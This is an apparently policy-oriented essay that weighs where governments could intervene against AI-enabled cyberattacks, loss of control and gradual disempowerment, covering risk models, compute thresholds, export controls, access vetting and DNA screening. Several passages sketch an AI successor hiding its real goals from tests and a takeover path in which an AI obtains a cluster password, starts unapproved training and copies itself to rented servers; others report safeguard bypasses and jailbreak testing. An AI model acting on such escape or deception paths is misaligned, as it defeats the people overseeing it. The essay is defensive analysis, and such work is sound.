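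The team approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to estimate how AI would change one of the scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small company. Each had to provide up to 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, discuss them with the others, and then revise them. According to SaferAI's summary of the project, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a study of one scenario costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks. For the other eight scenarios, the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five security experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

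The estimated damage was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. It was lower for ransomware attacks on large companies and for espionage by states. Part of that drop may be an artifact, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average.

Human and simulated experts both assessed the attack on the small company. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts also expected a much larger rise in total risk, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. Eight of the nine results rest on simulated experts, so the count of seven is weak evidence. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

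The results on bottlenecks, the steps where attackers fail most often, may be more useful for choosing a lever. In the small-company scenario without AI, gaining administrator rights was a bigger obstacle than moving from one machine to the next. With the AI of late 2025, moving between machines was the bigger obstacle. A measure that targets today's hardest step may therefore target the wrong one within a year or two.

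The misuse scenario mostly falls outside these models. The team dropped combinations it considered unrealistic, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure, and its two infrastructure models assume an attacker on the level of a leading state institution. A new kind of attack is also hard to model because the baseline number of attackers is zero, and zero multiplied by any increase is still zero. Someone would have to guess the absolute number of attackers instead.

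The models also assume that attackers have full use of the AI's dangerous skills, either because they got around a hosted AI model's safeguards or because they modified a downloadable one. Murray and colleagues left out a factor for the chance of getting such access because determined attackers could apparently get past most safeguards at the time. Without that factor, policymakers can't use the models to compare a measure at the AI provider with one at the utility, which is the choice they would face in the misuse scenario.

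A large estimated increase in risk doesn't show which measure would best reduce it. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports a small expert survey about worms, programs that spread between computers by themselves. The median estimate of the chance that at least one worm attack would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled when the experts assumed that the relevant AI capability was widely available. Yet they disagreed about which release and safeguard policies would reduce the risk most.

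### Five tests for a control point

Several companies already map the routes to severe cyber harm in this way and use the maps to choose tests and safeguards, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. There seem to be no established criteria for judging whether a step would make a good control point for public policy. The five below are an original synthesis, based on the methods above and on what a legal duty needs to work.

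1. The step is hard to avoid. Otherwise people will take another route, and the measure will achieve as little as in the invented example.
2. Few parties hold it. An agency can supervise five companies much more closely than 5,000.
3. Outsiders can see it. Officials can't enforce a rule about a step that leaves no trace outside the group or company taking it.
4. Some body has legal power over it, or could realistically get that power.
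5. It comes before the harm is irreversible. A court can award damages after a blackout, but not after a permanent loss of control.

Two steps in the misuse scenario look promising.

| Test | Renting access to the model | Breaking into the utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to avoid | Only if the group can't download or steal a model that is good enough | Yes, because every route ends at the utilities' systems |
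| Few parties | Yes, a small number of developers | No, a large region may have many utilities |
| Visible to outsiders | To the provider, but to officials only if the provider reports it | Only if the utility monitors its network well |
| Legal power | Would need a new law, such as the power to fine providers | Partly exists, since utilities are already regulated |
| Before irreversible harm | Yes | Yes, but perhaps only just |

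Neither step passes all five tests. Access to the model is easier to supervise, but a rule about it becomes less useful once a downloadable model can do the same job. Every attack route passes through the utilities' networks, so protecting them helps no matter which model the attackers use. But legal power alone doesn't protect them. Murray and colleagues describe typical mid-size US electric utilities as fairly well regulated but "compliant on paper but vulnerable in reality." A sensible plan would probably restrict access for as long as that works and use the time to strengthen the utilities.

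In the loss-of-control scenario, the possible control points are the company's decision to assign its research to AI systems and its later decision to use their successor after tests failed to detect the successor's real goals.

| Test | Assigning research to AI systems | Putting the successor to work |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to avoid | Yes in this scenario, though people could lose control in other ways | Yes, if the successor can do little without access to the company's systems |
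| Few parties | Yes, the frontier developers | Yes, the frontier developers |
| Visible to outsiders | Poorly, although heavy use of compute may give a clue | The decision could be, but the hidden goals are not |
| Legal power | A legislature would probably have to grant it | A legislature would probably have to grant it |
| Before irreversible harm | Yes | Yes, but there may be no later chance |

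Both steps do well on the first two tests and badly on visibility. A rule that banned or limited automated research would be hard to enforce while only the company knows how much of its research it has automated. The first lever should therefore be a duty to report this and let outside inspectors check it, which supports the call for transparency in Kokotajlo's Senate testimony. A duty to shut down dangerous systems fails the fifth test if it applies only after staff notice the problem.

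No step in the gradual scenario clearly passes. Murray and colleagues likewise don't claim that their method works for diffuse risks that build up over time, such as labor market disruption.

### Common failures

Many scenarios can't go through these tests because their steps are too broad. A step such as "the AI takes over" covers many separate events, and nobody can block all of them at once. Chin observes that arguments for a sudden loss of control "typically do not spell out the concrete physical pathways" to catastrophe. Their claim is that catastrophe is the default outcome once someone builds a superintelligent AI. This may be a good reason to worry, but finding a lever requires smaller steps. For example, the takeover could begin when an AI system obtains a password for a company's training cluster, starts a training run that nobody approved, and copies itself to rented servers elsewhere.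 The company's security team could block the first two steps, and the cloud provider might be able to block the third.

Other scenarios leave out who acted. Touzet and colleagues illustrate event trees with a model that is "released to the public without sufficient safeguards." The developer may have published it deliberately, an employee may have leaked it, or thieves may have stolen it. A licensing rule could help in the first case, but the other two call for better security.

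A scenario also needs dates and an order of events. If it doesn't say whether the company gave the successor access before or after testing it, nobody can tell whether a rule about tests would have helped. If a company could automate its research within one year while a new law takes two, the only useful levers are powers an agency already has. Dates also matter because the bottlenecks change as AI improves.

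A chain can include all its actors and dates and still leave too large a gap between two steps. In SaferAI's model of an attack on a mid-size utility, a state-level group causes outages of hours to days for tens of thousands of customers. In the misuse scenario, five people cut off a large region for weeks. Its author has to explain why recovery takes so much longer, perhaps because the attack destroys equipment that is hard to replace. If so, a reserve of spare equipment might prevent the worst outcome even if every earlier safeguard fails.

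### False precision

Detailed chains can make guesses look like measurements. At a workshop of 22 experts that partly informed Jackson and colleagues' list of open problems, participants doubted that the available data justify more complex models. Greater detail may give a "false sense of accuracy," because the results can depend heavily on assumptions with little evidence. For instance, a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be correlated. As with forecasts of extinction, there are no past cases to check the results against.

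In the comments on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a reader argued that experts would do better if SaferAI asked them directly how much damage to expect, because multiplying many small estimates leaves out effects that could outweigh everything else. For example, if attacks become very profitable, many more people will attempt them, and if losses grow, defenders will spend more on protection. The reader also objected that experts who agree on the narrow questions but not on the total must disagree with the model that connects them.

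SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that they may each imagine a different scenario when asked a broad one. It cited a textbook on expert judgment that favors breaking questions down, though the studies behind this advice date from 1988 to 1996. It conceded that it hadn't compared the two approaches, and that the models' biggest weakness is probably that they treat attackers and defenders as fixed. But an expert's overall estimate doesn't show which step contributes most to the risk, which someone choosing a measure needs to know.

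In defense of models, Jackson and colleagues point out that two models may give very different figures for yearly damage and still agree that measure A works better than B, and B better than C. This agreement may matter more for decisions than an accurate total. They add that the totals may be lower bounds, since each set of models covers only some of the ways things could go wrong. Such totals can help rank measures but can't show that a system is safe. Regulators may need a different kind of model to judge whether a risk has crossed a legal threshold. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose for this purpose Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that show how the probability of each event depends on others.

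The invented example partly supports the modelers. In a single chain, halving the probability of any step halves the probability of the whole chain, whether the step's probability was 0.4 or 0.04. An error in one of these figures therefore doesn't change which of two measures is better. The comparison depends much more on how far each measure would reduce the probability of its step, and on whether the author has left out a route. In the example, leaving out one route made a measure that reduces the risk by 27 percent appear to halve it.

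## When a scenario points to controls on computing power

Writers on AI policy probably name compute as a control point more often than any other. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialized chips in a large building, and only a few companies can make the chips, so this step is easy to see and involves few parties. But many scenarios involve very little compute when the harm occurs, and controls on compute may do little in those cases.

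### Why compute is easier to control than data or ideas

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for controls on compute. It compares compute with the other things a developer needs, and with the finished model, on four properties.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
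| Outsiders can detect it | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Its holder can exclude others | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Officials can quantify it | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Few suppliers provide it | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Compute is detectable because of its size. A supercomputer with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. The holder of a chip can also keep others from using it, whereas anyone can easily copy a published algorithm. The US government learned this in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict access to an encryption algorithm called RSA. Measuring compute mostly means counting chips and looking up their speed.

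A few companies dominate the supply chain for advanced AI chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced. Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data center GPUs, the chips used to train most AI models.

The last column shows why timing matters. A trained model is a set of files that people can copy, so controls on compute work best before or during training. Even then, satellite images may reveal a data center but not what runs inside it, so regulators still depend on what the owner reports.

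### What the scenario has to need

A control on compute can stop a catastrophe only if the catastrophe requires a very large training run or very many running copies. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, while a cluster of a few GPUs can run it afterward.

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization in Berkeley. He says a limit on training can work only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters and models trained below the limit are not dangerous.

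Some dangers already fail the second condition because they require little computing power. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 needed. Sastry and colleagues worry that a specialized biological model of similar size could help someone design a pathogen. They also describe how researchers removed the safety training from Meta's downloadable Llama 2 Chat with $200 and one GPU. A scenario that depends on training a small specialized model or removing a model's safety training needs a different policy lever.

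### Export controls on chips

The United States restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides on licenses. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which formally tells it that it needs a license to ship to a particular customer. This policy lever is complete because it has an actor, a legal power and a trigger.

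The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how such a lever can still fail. Megaspeed bought Nvidia chips that US officials later suspected were going to China. According to Gioino (2026), in *'Troubling and potentially telling'*, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. Nvidia says it stopped voluntarily, because it had received no "is informed" letter and Megaspeed was not on the government's blacklist. Senator Tim Scott has since ordered the Commerce Department to preserve its records and asked for a list of every such letter since January 2025. If Nvidia's account is right, the government had the power to act but left the decision to Nvidia.

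On December 1, 2026, two House committees questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for 11 hours. He said in a prepared statement that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. By the end of the day, according to Representative Gregory Meeks, he agreed under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted there. The two statements are compatible, since the chips could have gone through other buyers. EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang to Face Congress Over Megaspeed Probe* (2026) cautioned that day that public records did not establish illegal diversion.

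The Senate Banking Committee held its own hearing on December 3, reproduced in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). Scott, the committee's chair, raised a different problem, citing reports that Chinese developers use the internet to access advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A rule that only limits where companies may ship chips would not necessarily stop developers from renting them remotely.

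In the testimony, Huang could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, the figure that matters most for a risk scenario. EconoTimes' *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (2026) reports that the 253-page record of the House interview contains 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know."

A rough calculation shows why the number matters. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a plausible figure for an H100 during training.

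| Chips | Time to complete 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 8 years |
| 10,000 | About 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | About 1 month |

A thousand smuggled chips would therefore be of little use for training a frontier model from scratch, but plenty for running copies of a stolen or downloaded one. Export controls that let many chips through can still slow a rival's largest training runs, but they fail if the scenario only requires running a model.

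Even perfect export controls would only affect who can train advanced AI, so they would not help if an American company lost control of its own systems. Sastry and colleagues add that denying chips to China gives it more reason to build a supply chain without American involvement, which would eventually weaken the controls.

### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold applies a legal duty to any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. Laws express this amount in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps.

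| Law | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained on biological sequence data | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California's Senate Bill 53 (2025) | More than 10²⁶ | In force; first official review of its definitions due by January 1, 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | California's language since March 2026 | Enacted and amended |
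| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force; the Commission can also designate models below the threshold |

None of these laws forbids a large training run. The executive order required companies to notify the government before such a run and share the results of safety tests. California's law requires developers to report incidents and publish their safety frameworks. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), most of its duties apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, and outside analysts thought only a few models had passed the compute threshold by October 2025.

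Other lawmakers have followed California. Illinois is the third state with a statute on the most capable models, according to the Center for Data Innovation, and a bipartisan draft in the House would add a federal definition. The executive branch, however, has opposed such state laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes active federal opposition to them, and Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, writes that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's. As of mid-November, California's Senate Bill 53 was still law.

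### How a threshold erodes

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years a developer needs

original compute ÷ rᵗ.

If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years and about 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three. By then a developer could reach it without crossing even the European threshold.

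Threefold is close to an older estimate of 2.83 for 2012 to 2023. The newest estimate that covers all of training is higher. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Anson Ho, Epoch AI, February 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold.

| Yearly fall | Basis | After two years | After three years | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
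|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of Ho's range | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 years |
| 3× | Older estimates, rounded | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |
| 10× | Ho's best guess | 10²⁴ | 10²³ | 1 year |
| 50× | High end of Ho's range | 4 × 10²² | 8 × 10²⁰ | 7 months |

Ho's best guess is that the ability will take a hundredth as much compute after two years. The 1,000 chips that needed eight years would then need about a month if their owner knew the newer methods, so erosion and smuggling make each other worse.

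The range is wide because the evidence is poor. Companies often don't publish how much compute they used, and benchmarks become too easy before anyone can measure a long trend. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says his own numbers might change from day to day. The estimates also depend on the method used. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches its figure by giving subjective weights to different levels of ability. At the lower end, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), from October, lists an estimate of 3.2-fold a year that other researchers derived from the falling price of running downloadable models.

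Small developers may also benefit less from algorithmic progress than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of the gains up to 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the experiments, it was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern holds at larger scales, developers with small budgets gain less, and the table overstates how quickly a dangerous ability becomes cheap. However, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the estimate extends the trend to training runs 100,000 times larger. Ho also thinks better training data explains much of the progress, and small developers can use better data too.

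Bengio and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs grow about fivefold a year, so a fixed threshold starts to cover routine models that are far from the frontier. It also misses smaller models with the abilities that worried lawmakers. Critics of an earlier California bill predicted both problems, according to a July 2025 Carnegie Endowment article.

### Distillation, reinforcement learning and run-time compute

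The way a law counts compute creates further gaps. In *distillation*, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher." Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities using 3 percent of the training compute. If someone could distill a 10²⁶ FLOP model equally well, the student's own training would take only 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

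*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting the teacher model's compute toward a distilled model's total, as the European Commission has also proposed, because developers could otherwise leave out much of their work. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed that language. The teacher's compute is difficult to count when the teacher belongs to another company, since the student's developer may not know how much was used.

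*Reinforcement learning* improves a model after its initial training by rewarding successful answers. California's threshold includes the compute used for this, so developers can't avoid the law just by moving work to the later stage, but they can still end up using less compute in total. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on reinforcement learning with a smaller model.

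Training thresholds don't count the compute a model uses at run time. A model may do better on a hard problem if it reasons for longer, or if it makes many attempts and a program picks the best one. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that this shift threatens rules that treat the size of the initial training run as the bottleneck. Barnett is somewhat less worried about very heavy run-time use, because anyone using a model that is dangerous only when it runs on a huge amount of compute still needs a large cluster, which officials could monitor.

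Developers might also evade monitoring by splitting training across several clusters, each too small to attract attention. Researchers are getting better at training models this way. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering the size threshold for monitoring. Lowering the threshold would bring many more owners under supervision, which would weaken one of the main reasons for controlling compute, that there are few parties to supervise.

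### The case for a first filter

Defenders of thresholds mostly accept that compute is a poor measure of danger and propose a more limited use for it. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* treats a threshold as a way to identify models that deserve a closer look. Someone then has to test those models, because exceeding the threshold doesn't show that they are dangerous.

Compute has practical advantages as a filter. A developer can estimate it before training starts, but can't test a model's abilities until the model exists. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* points out that training one of the largest models costs at least tens of millions of dollars, so a high threshold exempts small companies without any extra rule. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds on these grounds, as the best available tool for limiting the burden of regulation.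 It responds to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who had asked whether the law should consider a system's actual risks instead of the cost and number of computations.

Sastry and colleagues also answer the erosion argument. A fixed level of ability gets cheaper to reach, but the best models keep needing more compute, so the few companies that build them remain easy to find. Controls on compute therefore work well if the danger comes from whichever model is the most advanced, but they don't help if it begins at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to find flaws in power grid software. Defenders of that software might have better AI by the time attackers reach that level, but the attackers would still have the ability they need.

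A first filter also has to let people correct its mistakes. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains that the European Commission may designate individual models below 10²⁵ FLOP because of their abilities. California relies on a yearly review. State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* sets a deadline of January 1, 2027, for the Department of Technology's first recommendations on whether to change the definitions. But the department only advises the legislature, and Ho's best guess is that a year is enough for a tenfold fall.

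### Regulating companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that the law should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. A regulator would identify the companies at the frontier and set duties for how they work.

Placing duties on the company avoids much of the trouble with counting computing power. A company keeps the same duties if it switches from larger training runs to reinforcement learning or run-time reasoning. It also suits dangers that arise before a product exists. Automated researchers could cause harm inside a company that never releases them, and a duty that depends on release would not cover that case.

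California already combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page defines a "large frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model above the compute threshold and that, together with its affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports that some observers worry companies will stay just below one threshold or the other. Including affiliates makes it harder to hide revenue in a subsidiary. But a laboratory with billions from investors and no product to sell could still fall below the revenue threshold, whereas a test based on research spending would cover it.

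*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) still lists which companies to cover among the decisions California faces as it implements the law. Company-based rules also have a gap, since they miss a small developer that distills a dangerous model cheaply. Lowering the size limit to cover every such developer would give up the rules' main advantage, which is that regulators supervise only a few companies.

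### Compute in the three running examples

The loss-of-control scenario suits controls on compute best. The company needs large training runs to produce successor models, and it probably needs to run a great many copies of its models to do the research. Only a few companies have that much compute, and officials could act before the harm occurs. A training threshold alone would miss an important part of the danger, because it does not show how a company uses its models after training. The duty to report automated research would fill this gap if companies had to state how much compute they devote to it. The cut in research compute that Kokotajlo suggested to the Senate would rely on the same information.

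Such a duty has to take effect early. Barnett warns that a model able to automate AI research could make training so much more efficient that the next model might need far less compute. Nobody has a reliable way to prove to outsiders that every copy of the first model has been deleted, so governments would have to monitor the running of models as well as their training, which is much harder. He therefore proposes an internationally verified limit on training before such a model exists.

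In the misuse scenario, controls on compute mainly delay the attack. While only a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP can find the flaws, a compute threshold identifies the few developers that must guard against attackers. If the compute needed falls tenfold each year, a developer could train such a model with 10²⁴ FLOP two years later, and one of the many companies able to afford that might publish it. The five attackers could then run it on so few chips that export controls wouldn't stop them. The threshold is still worth having if utilities use those two years to fix their software, but a plan that relies on it permanently will fail.

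Compute isn't a useful control point in the gradual scenario, even though that scenario also needs a lot of it to run enough copies of AI to replace millions of workers. No single training run or data center causes the loss of influence, and the same chips that run AI replacing an accountant may also run AI that helps a doctor. A cap low enough to preserve people's influence would restrict nearly every use of AI, including the ones people want. A threshold wouldn't help either, because firms could replace workers with models that comply with the law.

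## When a scenario points to controls on access

Controls on compute do little once a dangerous model exists and runs on a few chips. A plan can then try to control people's access to the model, meaning who may use it or obtain a copy, or the model's own access to networks, accounts and machines.

The misuse scenario calls for limits on who can use the model. These work when the harm requires a model that only its developer hosts, because the developer can refuse a customer or close an account. The loss-of-control scenario calls for limits on what the model can access, which work when the harm requires permissions that somebody grants and could withhold. Neither kind of limit helps much in the gradual scenario, where ordinary firms are legitimate customers and give their AI systems wide permissions because they want the work done.

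### Ways to limit users

In a *staged release*, a developer gives a model to a small group first and widens access as its safeguards improve. Identity checks tie an account to a real person or company. A *vetted program* gives defenders, such as a power company's security team, abilities that the public version blocks. These controls all depend on protecting the model's *weights*, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without an account.

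Anthropic combined these measures for Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, which it announced on April 7, 2026, but didn't release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to use the model for defensive security work, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

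Anthropic based the restriction on what the model could do. Claude Mythos had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Willison's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). In a later test, reported in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a publicly known Windows flaw. Many organizations take far longer to install a fix. These findings don't show how many attackers would have used the model, but they are strong evidence of its ability, which is what a capability threshold measures.

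By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. On June 2 Anthropic invited about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, bringing the total to roughly 200. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic chose them because a successful attack on any member's software could be catastrophic. For most members, Anthropic estimated that such an attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included power and water organizations, and every new member had to meet security requirements before getting access.

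| Date in 2026 | Who could use the model | Version |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Roughly 50 organizations | Mythos Preview |
| June 2 | About 150 more, once they met the requirements | Mythos Preview |
| June 9 | The public | Fable 5, with safeguards |
| June 9 | Project Glasswing partners | Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity safeguards |
| June 12 | Nobody outside Anthropic | Both versions suspended |
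| June 26 | A set of US organizations | Mythos 5 |
| July 1 | The public again | Fable 5, with an added safeguard |
| October 6 | Security professionals who pass a check | Mythos 5.1 and other models, in three tiers |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. In Fable, separate AI systems called *classifiers* screen for dangerous requests. When they detect one about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older, weaker model answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happens in under 5 percent of sessions. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around the safeguards for almost any request. They found none, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress toward one.

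### A ban on some users that became a ban on all

Three days after the June 9 launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and gotten it to identify several software flaws. For one flaw, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit it.

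Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argues that the government's letter gave no details of the danger and that other public models could find the same flaws. Anthropic's later tests supported the second point, though the company had an obvious interest in the result. The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026) reports a partial reversal in late June. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases.

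The order had an actor and a legal power behind it, but its terms didn't match the danger. A way around the safeguards works for American and foreign attackers alike. Because nobody had set up nationality checks beforehand, restricting some users also cut off the defenders the program was supposed to help. A legislator who wants officials to be able to restrict access to hosted models should first require developers to know who their users are.

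### How vetting works

Anthropic had a fuller system of checks by October. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the system exists because the skills needed to find and fix a flaw also help an attacker exploit it. The public models therefore block most security work, and professionals have to apply to have some restrictions lifted. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms. "Red team" here means people who attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

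| Tier | Who can apply | Main checks | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Photo ID and possibly a live selfie; organizations also give a registration number | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organizations | Evidence of genuine testing work, background checks, strict account security | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organizations that test critical systems such as power grids | In-depth review together with the US government | 25 | None |

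An identity check shows who someone is but reveals little about what they intend. In the misuse scenario, one of the five attackers might use genuine documents to get lowest-tier access. The program limits the damage by reserving offensive work for vetted organizations and keeping records of use, so that Anthropic can spot misuse and close the account. A stolen company account would be more dangerous, so applicants must also secure their own systems.

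These checks show that a legal duty to identify the users of dangerous models would be workable. But Anthropic set the terms, and it may withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees violations. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic also decides the new application. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the result as a new center of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. A security firm without access competes at a disadvantage, and a small utility may never apply.

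Other developers can also choose different terms. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI has a similar program and that the government asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic went further on November 30 and paused the general release of new advanced models until its safety and security measures catch up. Anthropic could freely reverse that decision. Restricted access would be a durable policy lever only if a public body set the test that triggers it, approved the vetting criteria, and heard appeals.

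### Open-weight models limit the time available

Once a model is *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download its weights, nobody can vet its users, record their requests or withdraw their access. The best open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by some months, so restricting access to a given ability stops working after roughly that long.

Anthropic's tests in June included Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights. Kimi could find the same flaws that Fable had found in the Amazon report and produce the same demonstration. Much weaker models also produced the demonstration, so the result doesn't show that Kimi matched Mythos, but it does mean that cutting off Fable could not have kept that ability from attackers. In early June, Anthropic wrote that it expected many other companies to have models comparable to Mythos within 6 to 12 months, between December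 2026 and June 2027, and warned that they could release them without safeguards.

A restricted release therefore protects a system only if

time to find the flaw + time to write a fix + time to install it < lead over the first unrestricted model.

Suppose defenders find a flaw in grid software after one month, the vendor needs two months to fix it, and the utility installs updates every six months. In the worst case, the utility is protected from the flaw after nine months. If an open-weight model with the same skill appears after eight, attackers have a month to exploit the flaw. Better vetting wouldn't change this, but a utility that installed the fix within a month of its release would be protected after four.

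The numbers are invented, but Anthropic also writes that the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to checking, disclosing and fixing them. Any plan based on access therefore needs to include money for repairs. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for groups that help volunteer maintainers secure widely used software. A government could do more, because it already regulates utilities and could require them to install critical fixes by a deadline.

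Developers can also try to lengthen their lead. Fable's classifiers, for example, screen for large-scale attempts by rivals to distill it. Theft of the weights would end the lead at once. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists some of the defenses the company has added since April, including fewer accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and computing clusters that block all outgoing traffic by default. A rule that allowed only vetted customers but let a developer store the weights carelessly would leave theft as the easiest way around it.

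### DNA orders as a control point

Access controls can apply to things other than the AI model. In a biological misuse scenario, someone uses AI to help design or obtain a dangerous pathogen. To turn a design into a physical organism, they would usually need synthetic DNA, which laboratories order from specialized suppliers. Controls could therefore apply to orders placed with this fairly small number of companies.

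Screening an order for synthetic DNA has two parts. The supplier compares the ordered sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and it checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. If something looks wrong, staff can ask questions, refuse the order or alert the authorities. Many large suppliers already do this voluntarily through an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium.

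| Test for a control point | Ordering synthetic DNA |
|---|---|
| Hard to avoid | Mostly, but some suppliers may not screen, and laboratories can buy machines that make DNA on site |
| Few parties | Yes, compared with the number of people who can use an AI model |
| Visible to outsiders | Yes, to the supplier |
| Legal power | Partly, through conditions on public research money; a general duty needs legislation |
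| Before irreversible harm | Yes |

Screening DNA orders has a large advantage over vetting AI users, because it works whether the customer used a hosted model, an open-weight one or no AI at all. It also burdens science less. As a precaution, Anthropic initially had Fable pass most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model, which affected many harmless researchers. A DNA supplier has to look closely only at orders that raise concern.

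The rules for this control point are weaker than they should be. In April 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a framework under which researchers with federal funding would buy only from suppliers that screen. The framework relied on the government's control over its grants, so it did not cover buyers who used private money. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a new one. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 again called for requiring federally funded institutions to use suppliers that screen, and for enforcing the requirement rather than relying on voluntary assurances.

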